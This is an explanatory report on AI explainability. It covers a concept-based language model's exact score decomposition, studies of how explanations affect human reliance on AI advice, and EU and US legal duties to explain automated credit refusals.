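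To check the names, the team showed people the words most typical of each concept in a sample of 100. People reported a recognisable idea in 55% of their responses and mostly noise in 17%. In a second test, on 34 concepts, people rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The names therefore seem to suit the text they came from, although the second test covered only 34 of the 33,732 concepts.

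To check separately whether the trained model uses each concept in the sense of its name, the team had a language model rate how well each name matched the words that the concept makes most likely. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

### An exact sum with unnamed parts

Steerling inserts its concept layer just before the step that scores the possible next words. The layer splits the final hidden state h into three parts:

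h = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Each Kᵢ is the direction of a named concept and kᵢ is its activity, between 0 and 1. Each Uⱼ is the direction of one of about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns without labels, and uⱼ is its activity. The residual ε is whatever remains. Since the last step of the model is linear, the score of any word y is also a sum:

score(y) = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

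where W_y is the list of weights for that word. An invented breakdown for the word "refuse" might look like this:

| Part of the hidden state | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Named concept: credit history | 2.0 |
| Named concept: formal letters | 0.5 |
| Unnamed concepts | 2.0 |
| Residual | 0.5 |
| Total | 5.0 |

LIME approximates a model, whereas this sum is always exact, partly because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. Even randomly chosen concepts would therefore produce an exact sum, so the explanation is informative only if the residual is small and the concepts are named correctly.

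Training therefore includes several penalties besides the ordinary one for predicting the wrong word. One encourages the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss, and another discourages the two groups from carrying the same information. A third rewards the model for detecting the named concepts. The labels show that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which word, so this penalty uses the probability that it occurs at least once:

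1 − Πₜ(1 − kₜ)

where kₜ is the concept's activity at word t. Activities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three words give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the scores in the base model, and the residual for the other 12.4%. The 87.6% combines named and unnamed concepts without giving a figure for each, so an auditor cannot tell from it how much of an answer the names explain. In the invented example, concepts account for 90% of the score by the same measure, but the named ones supply only half.

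An earlier paper, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), described a concept layer with no residual. The team later kept a residual because small models trained without one performed too much worse. Guide Labs also says that removing the residual from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks, which would mean that most of the useful information passes through concepts of one kind or the other.

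The sum covers only the last step of the calculation. The concept layer holds about 4% of the model's parameters, and the layers below it, which determine how active each concept is, remain a black box. Steerling uses integrated gradients to connect the answer to the prompt. The baseline is a "masked word" symbol, which appeared constantly in training because the model was trained to fill in hidden words. This is better than an arbitrary zero, but the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for integrated gradients still apply. Steerling can also retrieve similar passages from its training data, though Madsen and colleagues stress that similarity does not show that a passage caused the output.

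### What the concept layer costs

To measure the cost of the concept layer, Madsen and colleagues trained small models of two types with and without it. One type writes from left to right, and the other fills in masked words, as Steerling does. With ten times the computing power, the prediction loss of left-to-right models fell by about 13% without the layer and about 15% with it. For the masked-word models, the figures were about 11% and 15%, respectively. They conclude that the cost is a small offset that stays the same as models scale up. They also found that the concept measures improved with more computing power.

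The steeper improvement is partly an artefact, as the team acknowledges. The concept layer makes up 89% of the smallest model's parameters, which holds that model back and makes the larger ones look better. The tests also cover a narrower range than the paper's "three orders of magnitude" suggests, because the computing budgets for the small models differ by a factor of about 50. Steerling itself used roughly 250 times the largest of those budgets, but the team did not train an ordinary model of the same size on the same data for comparison.

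The next table compares Steerling's average benchmark scores, in per cent, with those of other public models of similar size. The base versions only continue text, while the instruction versions are trained to answer requests.

| Model | Base version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
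| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version scores about 10% below the average of the others, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The instruction version, which is closer to what a lender or public office would use, scores about 26% below. Less computing power and training mistakes, such as hiding too many words at once, probably explain part of the gap. Without an otherwise identical model that lacks the concept layer, nobody can tell how much of the gap that layer causes. All of these models are also far weaker than the best ones in late 2026.

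### Tests from outside the company

Basu and colleagues also tested Steerling on their patient cases. Of 132 hazards that physicians had written, the model flagged 47 and missed 85. They then changed the activity of the 20 named concepts most associated with each kind of hazard. The best setting corrected 17 of the 85 misses but made the model miss 25 of the 47 hazards it had flagged. Changing randomly chosen concepts corrected 26 misses and caused 29 new ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

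This result suggests that an official could not easily correct a wrong answer by editing concepts. It is weaker evidence about whether the concept explanations are faithful. Basu and colleagues describe the library as medical, although only 8% of it is, and they probably used the base version of the model, which was not trained to follow instructions. They also changed activities in the concept layer, whereas Guide Labs steers by adding a concept's direction to earlier layers. In the company's own tests, that method scored 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, while naming the concept in the prompt scored 1.16 with an earlier version of the model.

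*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) used Steerling's concept explanations to study why certain examples in the prompt made its answers to health questions more overconfident. The largest changes were in concepts about procedures and general reasoning, not medicine. This is a plausible and useful lead, but the researchers relied on the explanations without testing them.

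### What an auditor could rely on

An auditor can try to reverse engineer any model whose parameters are open to inspection, including models that lenders already use. At best, this leads to an experiment like the one that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that a particular feature affected an answer. But the auditor may not find such a feature, and a second auditor might report a different circuit for the same decision. A regulator that accepted this kind of evidence would have to specify the method in advance.

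A model like Steerling can produce a breakdown for every word it writes, and two auditors who examine the same output will get the same numbers, which makes the record much easier to check. But a lender can get this record only by adopting such a model, which for now means accepting weaker performance and a breakdown with a large unnamed share.

Neither approach can establish that a factor played no part. Suppose Steerling is given a loan application that mentions the applicant's religion, as in the experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, and an auditor finds that the concepts related to religion contributed almost nothing to the word "refuse". The mention of religion could still have caused the refusal by making a concept such as "credit risk" more active in the layers below. The breakdown would then show only credit risk. As with written reasons, only rerunning the model without the mention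 of religion could rule this out.

Internal methods can help the auditor decide what to change in such tests, because a list of active features or concepts may include a factor nobody had considered. Google DeepMind's team used its autoencoder to find the formatting differences in its data. An auditor could examine a lender's model in the same way before choosing which sentences to alter.

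## What people do with explanations

Loan officers, doctors and applicants usually can't test an explanation by rerunning the model, as an auditor can. To find out how people use explanations, researchers show them the same predictions with and without explanations, then measure how well they predict the model's output, catch its errors or make decisions. The comparison group needs to see the predictions too, because people who receive an explained prediction may do better than people with no help simply because of the prediction.

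### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Rudin argues that people who can read a model can catch its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested similar ideas in four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers, who estimated the prices of New York flats with a linear model's help. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions. The researchers varied only the number of inputs the model used (two or eight) and whether people could see its coefficients.

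In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of the two-input model guessed its predictions much better than the other groups did, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations judging from the test statistics. But on ordinary flats they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

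The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake roughly 0.2 standard deviations less than people who couldn't. The gap was about 0.3 standard deviations in a second experiment with 750 people.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd layout. In their third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the gap disappeared. In the fourth, a warning that the flat was unusual also removed the gap.

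The visible coefficients did help the researchers find flats that the model would misprice. Readable models may therefore be more useful to developers and auditors, who have time to look for weaknesses, than to somebody handling one case.

### Agreeing with right and wrong advice

Many early studies found that explanations improved decisions, but usually on tasks where the AI was far more accurate than people. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with help from an AI that explained its answers. The AI alone reached 87%. On such a task, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy.

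In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the important words highlighted by LIME reached 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

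The averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and law questions when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there and learned to trust it less.

The largest recent summary on this question, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), is similarly discouraging. It combined 27 articles about classification tasks. People with explained AI advice did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people with unexplained advice (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). On the beer task, 0.09 standard deviations would be about half a percentage point. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the advantage over unexplained advice was 0.05,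 which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions scored 0.11, similar past cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. An earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two did alone, with losses mainly in decision tasks.

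### Trials with professionals

An obvious objection is that many of these participants were crowd workers who earned a few dollars for low-stakes tasks. A doctor has more reason to study an explanation and more knowledge to check it against. The results from three medical trials are somewhat better, but uneven:

| Participants and task | Explanation added to the AI's advice | Change in accuracy |
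|---|---|---|
| 76 dermatologists, melanoma | Reasons like those a dermatologist would give | +2.8 points (79.9% to 82.7%) |
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain scans | Saliency maps | +0.8 points (87.7% to 88.5%), not significant |
| 47 radiologists, varied scans | GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning | +7.2 points |

In the first trial, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 34 dermatologists did better with explanations and 20 did worse. The same dermatologists worked with and without explanations, so practice may account for some of the gain. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes the neurosurgeons' trial. The AI's predictions had already raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, which left little for the saliency maps to add.

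In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. One group had no AI, and the other three saw either a diagnosis alone, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. The group shown the reasoning was the most accurate, 12.2 points above the group with no AI.

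Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right. However, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time without it, so the reasoning did not help them reject errors. The trial is encouraging, but part of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 75% when it did not. In cases where its advice was equally good in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect.

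The ranked list was clearly worse. When its first suggestion was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop considering other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete.

Citations can have a similar effect. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer 736 questions in total, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when physicians had the right answer and the model then gave a wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the model, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the trial had no group that saw the model's answers without sources, so it cannot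 show how much the citations themselves contributed.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to study people who planned nurses' shifts with AI advice. Participants liked the explanations and spent more time looking at them, but the explanations did not change how much of the advice they accepted.

### Reasons written by a language model

Doctors can check a model's reasons against their own training, but many users of language models have no such knowledge. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recreated that situation. They asked 125 people with a high-school education to judge answers to very hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong, and each of the five groups saw something different:

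| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this for one-sided arguments, but the traces raised acceptance of right answers only. Arguments on both sides gave the best balance. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so chance could explain a gap of seven points.

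People found the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning traces. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments after seeing the answer, so they could not have described how the first model reached it.

### Why people rely too much, and what helps

Distraction seems to have caused the trouble with the flats. Another proposed mechanism is that people treat a fluent explanation as a sign of competence. Palod and colleagues speculate that readers assume an answer must be right because the reasoning trace resembles the way an expert solves a problem. Bansal and colleagues cite older psychological research in which explanations from other people also made listeners agree with wrong claims.

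A review of clinical studies, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, also links over-reliance to very reassuring explanations and to time pressure. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites evidence that people who view AI favourably are worse at noticing its errors. Most experiments give people little chance to learn when the AI fails. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a follow-up to the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, found only ten studies that told participants how they were doing during the main task.

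Several designs reduce over-reliance, but each has a cost or works only some of the time:

- **Asking for the person's own judgement first.** This seemed to help with the unusual flats. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors most when they came before the doctors had formed a view.
- **Explaining the alternative as well.** Bansal and colleagues did this whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their final decisions were no more accurate.
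- **Showing the evidence.** In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people had the source documents at hand. Explanations did not increase over-reliance, and people often used the documents to spot persuasive but misleading ones. The dermatology trial suggests that this protection fails when a source only seems to support the answer.

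Making people more suspicious is not enough, because they may also reject good advice. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which several interventions reduced over-reliance on a language model without making people better at telling good advice from bad. In *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, doctors received highly accurate advice without explanations and still misjudged 29% of cases. Their comments suggest they wanted reasons when the advice contradicted their own estimate. Explanations might have helped in those cases, but the trial did not test them.

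### Real workplaces and contested decisions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments in which nobody's treatment or loan depended on the answer. One large field experiment, *Directional AI Advice* (2026), covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital. Some patients could consult a chatbot before their appointment. The chatbot tended to steer them away from medication and towards tests, and their treatment shifted in the same direction. This shows that AI advice can affect real decisions, even when it reaches the doctor through the patient. But the experiment did not compare explained with unexplained advice, so it does not test the laboratory results on explanations. Spitzer and colleagues say their own findings still need to be tested in field experiments.

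There is even less evidence on whether explanations help people contest decisions. The experiments above tested people who make or check judgements, not applicants challenging a refusal. Haag counted only correct classifications, so the score of −0.02 for counterfactuals doesn't show that they are useless to applicants, for whom Wachter and colleagues designed them.

People's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor measure of whether they can use it. The review of medical imaging describes a trial in which 118 people without medical expertise preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of attribution, and reported more understanding and trust. But an applicant can feel well informed and still miss an error in their file. Researchers could test this directly by giving people refusals, some based on planted errors, and counting how many people find the error and get the decision changed.

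### Unusable explanations and misleading ones

An explanation can be faithful but too hard to use. The visible eight-input model was an exact explanation of itself, yet the people who saw it were the worst at predicting its output. A correct Shapley value also fails to help if a loan officer misreads it as the effect of changing an input. Better presentation can solve this problem, for instance by stating how much a clean payment record would add.

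*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes a way to measure how much people could gain if explanations were presented better. It compares the accuracy people reach with an explanation to the accuracy an ideal user could reach with it. In two earlier experiments, on detecting deceptive texts and judging the tone of reviews, ideal use of the explanations could have raised accuracy by roughly 10% and 15% over the AI's prediction alone. If an ideal user would gain almost nothing from an explanation, there is no point in redesigning its display.

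Better presentation does harm when an explanation is persuasive but unfaithful to the model, as "the account is too new" was for the lender's original formula. The remedy is to test the explanation against the model before anyone sees it, because users are unlikely to notice that it is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one explanation at a time trusted unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones.

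Researchers can test whether users pay attention to an explanation's content by showing them false ones. In ten cases, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the contributions among the inputs and showed the result to clinicians choosing insulin doses, without telling them. A lender could run the same check on its loan officers. If they approve the same applications with shuffled reasons as with real ones, the reasons are not helping them review the decision.

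## What the law requires and which methods can meet it

A lender may owe an applicant an explanation even if explanations do little to help its loan officers. In the European Union this duty comes from data protection law and the newer AI Act, and in the United States from a credit law of the 1970s. None of these laws requires a particular explanation method, so lenders have to judge which methods would satisfy a court.

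### A refused phone contract

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman whom the court documents call CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that it had told her enough and that trade secrecy protected the rest.

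The company had given CK a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had "equal weighting". This information suggested that her credit was very good, so it could not explain the refusal. An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019. The company disclosed nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied. CK sued again, and the Vienna court hearing her case asked the EU's highest court what information the company had to give her.

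An expert for the Vienna court thought that CK needed at least:

- the personal data that went into her score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company gave her on each factor
- the ranges within which different answers received the same value

To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then have recalculated her own score and compared it with other people's.

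### What counts as an explanation in EU data law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision made without human involvement seriously affects them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of its result. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively use their GDPR right to contest such decisions without understanding the reasons for them.

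The explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The Court added several details:

- A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. A complicated model does not excuse the company from explaining it.
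- A national court could accept a statement of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result.
- If the assessment behind CK's refusal differed from the one the company had shown her, the company must explain how it reached the real one.

The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. In the loan example, "the account is too new" would fail this requirement because the lender never applied that principle. The Court accepts simplification, so an approximate explanation is not automatically unlawful, but one that names an input the model ignores would be much harder to defend.

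A short points table would probably meet the Court's standard. The Court objected to complex formulas, but a table that gives the applicant 40 points to start with, 20 for a steady income and none for the payment record is easy to follow. For a black-box model, the Court's remark about changes in the data suggests using counterfactual explanations, although these can leave out other inputs that the model used. The Court's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people should understand both which of their data were used and how.

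The lender would be safer if it described the effect of changing each input, including those that make no difference. But a model with hundreds of inputs would need hundreds of descriptions, so the lender would have to choose which to include and could leave out the awkward ones.

### Trade secrets and the problem of checking

A company cannot refuse to explain a decision just because the explanation would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the scores that the expert wanted for comparison. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law does not allow this because the interests must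 be weighed in each case.

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify that the decision was really based on it. The Court did not give her a general right to do this. She can check that her personal data are correct and demand an account of the procedure the company actually used. But if the company keeps its formula secret, only an authority or a court may be able to compare that account with the model, and it would need technical staff to do so.

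The ruling left the Vienna court to decide what CK would receive. It also leaves a gap, because if a loan officer reads the score and then makes the decision, the lender can argue that the decision was not solely automated and that this right does not apply.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, meaning AI for purposes where mistakes can seriously harm people. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) by Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European association. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, which uses it, such as a bank that buys a scoring model.

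Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. It does not require an interpretable model, so a provider could sell a bank a black box with Shapley values for every score, as long as the bank's staff could understand them. Because people often misread Shapley values, the instructions would have to explain what the values compare and what they don't predict.

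Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* lets people request an explanation from the deployer if they believe a decision that relied on a high-risk system's output significantly harmed their interests. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article excludes AI in critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

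*EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, points out that this right also covers decisions in which a person took part. The right therefore fills the gap that the GDPR leaves when a loan officer makes the final decision. For the example applicant, the lender might have to say that the model gave a score of 60 when approval requires 70, that an officer could have overruled it but did not, and that the missed payment was the main reason. Explanation methods can supply only the main reason, so the lender has to document the officer's role separately.

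The guide also notes that the provider does not answer applicants' requests, so the deployer depends on the provider's instructions. If those instructions are vague, a bank may be required to give an explanation that it cannot produce.

### The delay and the missing standards

Article 13 is not in force yet. The EU's high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed that July, postponed them. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring and hiring, the rules now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028.

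The main reasons were that national authorities and technical standards were not ready. A harmonised standard turns a general legal requirement into specifications engineers can follow, and the law presumes that a system meeting the standard complies with that requirement. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European Commission asked two standards bodies in May 2023 to write the standards for high-risk systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on how providers should manage quality, while the others were still in development.

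Providers have no official specification of what makes a system transparent enough under Article 13. A standard could, for example, require them to report the baseline behind each attribution, or to show that changing a named input changes the score. Without one, a provider can pick a method and a test that favour its product, because the common tests of faithfulness rank explanations differently.

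Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the postponement only provided more time, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are mostly cosmetic. Supporters of stronger duties could also object that Article 13 remains as general as before. The extra time will help only if the standards are ready before the new deadline.

The Act will apply to a lender's system already in use when the high-risk rules start only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a benefits office, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The exemption gives private lenders a reason not to redesign old systems. It is unclear when retraining counts as a significant change of design. Refitting the loan formula's coefficients might not count, but replacing the payment record with the age of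 the account arguably should.

### Does Article 86 already apply?

On paper, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The new regulation did not change this date, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* shows as the one set before the amendment. Under the amended list of start dates, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the whole Act applies from 2 August 2026 except for certain named chapters and articles, and Article 86 is not one of them.

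An applicant may struggle to use Article 86 before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The applicant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already lists credit scoring.

The exemption for systems in use before December 2027 is a bigger obstacle because its wording covers the whole Act, not just the postponed rules. A lender could argue that Article 86 will not apply to its current scoring system until it significantly changes the system's design after that date. A court would have to decide whether the EU meant to create a right that hardly anyone could use for its first 16 months. Until it does, a refused applicant has a stronger case under the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

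The 2026 regulation also now allows, but does not require, companies to process sensitive data, such as religion or ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias, even if their system is not high-risk. A lender could use this permission to compare real applicants and check whether its model disadvantages a religious minority.

The European Union also gave its AI Office the power to order companies to give it access to certain AI systems and explain them. This power covers many systems built on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, when the same company or group develops both the model and the system. There are exceptions, particularly in sectors with their own supervisors. The office could use its access to rerun a model with altered inputs instead of relying on the company's explanation.

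### Principal reasons in American credit law

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Shanklin and colleagues trace the duty to the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits discrimination in lending. A lender that refuses credit, or makes certain unfavourable changes to existing credit, must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the principal reasons. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, requires these reasons to be specific, so a lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

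The CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons for denying credit to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may list only factors the system scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason for the decision. As in the European ruling, the word "actually" rules out reasons that sound plausible but were not factors in the decision.

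The American duty is broader than the GDPR right because it applies whether a person or a model makes the decision, but it requires less detail. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so giving "missed payments" as the reason can be enough, without stating the 30 points or the score needed for approval.

Shanklin and colleagues describe two purposes behind the notices. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to state their reasons, and it wanted applicants to learn where they fell short and to correct errors in their records. An inaccurate notice defeats both purposes, because it could hide an illegal reason behind a legal one or send the applicant to check the wrong entry.

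### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2022 the CFPB issued Circular 2022-03, reminding lenders that they must explain refusals even if they use advanced algorithms (CU Times, 2022). The following year, CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned that ticking a box on the sample forms' checklist of common reasons is sufficient only if that box states the specific, principal reason. The circular also noted that some complex models use data from consumer surveillance, which the checklist may not cover.

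The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with much of its other guidance. Shanklin and colleagues point out that this did not affect the statute, Regulation B or the official interpretation. The withdrawal removed a clear statement of how the CFPB interpreted the rules, but it did not exempt complicated models from them.

Since 21 July 2026, an amended Regulation B has stated that ECOA prohibits only intentional discrimination, which includes choosing a neutral factor as a deliberate stand-in for a protected characteristic. The regulation previously also recognised disparate impact, meaning that a neutral rule could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group more than others. A lender could defend such a rule by showing a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less discriminatory way. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes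 the amendment, describes it in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

Suppose the lender's model used the age of the account, and recent immigrants had newer accounts than other applicants with equally good payment records. Under the old rule, an immigrant could have asked why the lender did not use payment records instead, since a model based on them fits its data equally well. Applicants could therefore draw legal arguments from the Rashomon set. Under the new rule, the applicant would need evidence that the lender chose account age to disadvantage immigrants. A notice giving "the account is too new" as the reason would be accurate but would not provide that evidence.

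NCLC notes that, despite the amendment, people can still bring disparate-impact claims over home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and over other credit under some state laws. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court to strike the amendment down. The rules on adverse action notices did not change.

### The loan refusal as a notice

A lender could use Shapley values to choose the reasons for the example applicant's notice, but the result depends on which version it uses.

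| Method | Steady income | Payment record | Account age | Reasons on the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent replacement | +12.5 | −12.5 | 0 | Missed payments |
| Conditional on the data | +11.7 | −5.8 | −5.8 | Missed payments, account too new |
| Compared with an approved applicant | 0 | −30 | 0 | Missed payments |

The conditional version produces an unlawful notice because it lists the age of the account, which the lender's formula does not score. If the notice had room for only one reason, the lender would have to choose between the tied factors and might name only the account's age. That would also break the rule by leaving out the real reason. Researchers still disagree about whether Shapley values should be true to the model or true to the data, but for these notices Regulation B requires them to be true to the model.

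The official interpretation suggests two ways to choose reasons, though lenders may use others. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who barely qualified, or with the average among all applicants. In the loan example, everyone who qualifies has 10 points for a clean record and 20 more for having both a clean record and a steady income. The average among all applicants is 5 points for each, and the example applicant has none for either. Since the applicant has a steady income, both methods lead to the payment record as the reason, and neither can lead to the age of the account.

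These methods suit models that score each factor separately. They work less well for an applicant with neither a steady income nor a clean payment record if the model adds 20 points for having both, because those points do not belong to either factor alone. Shapley values split the 20 points equally between the two factors. This applicant scores 50 points less than an approved applicant, and the Shapley values attribute 30 of those points to income and 20 to the payment record.

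The notice would list both reasons without stating that the applicant has to fix both. Regulation B does not require the lender to disclose this, but a counterfactual explanation would show it.

A counterfactual is a risky replacement for a notice because the smallest change that leads to approval may not involve every principal reason. If either of two changes would be enough and the lender mentions only the easier one, it may leave out a factor the law requires it to disclose.

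### How one bank proposed to choose its reasons

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo designed for real notices. The bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure works in four steps:

1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant would understand. Several measures of past borrowing might become "credit history".
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
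3. Divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors, using a version of Shapley values called Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap.
4. Put the factors with the largest shares on the notice.

Like independent replacement, B-Shap ignores correlations between inputs in the lender's records, so it gives no credit to an input the model doesn't use. The last row of the table of Shapley values above is a small example.

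Grouping factors can remove this advantage. If the lender combined the payment record and the age of the account into "credit history", the notice would name a factor the model scored, but the applicant could not tell which part mattered.

Shanklin and colleagues look for the test of faithfulness that is implicit in this procedure. They show that it picks the notice N, with k factors, that has the highest value of

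Corr( s(x) − s(x with D replaced), share of N's factors that are in D )

Here s(x) is the model's log-odds that the applicant will default, and D is a random group of factors that switch to the approved values. The groups are drawn using the same weights as in Kernel SHAP. A notice scores well if the predicted risk tends to fall further when D includes more of the factors it lists. The bank would have to justify two choices in this procedure.

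Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference profile should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the applicant did not qualify. The procedure allows this, but the bank's researchers illustrated it with a very favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every input. Compared with that profile, an applicant whose income is only just too low would seem to fall far short on income. The notice could then list income instead of a reason that did more to keep the applicant below the threshold.

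The other choice is how to treat factors that interact. In one of their examples, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | B-Shap share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
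| High use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

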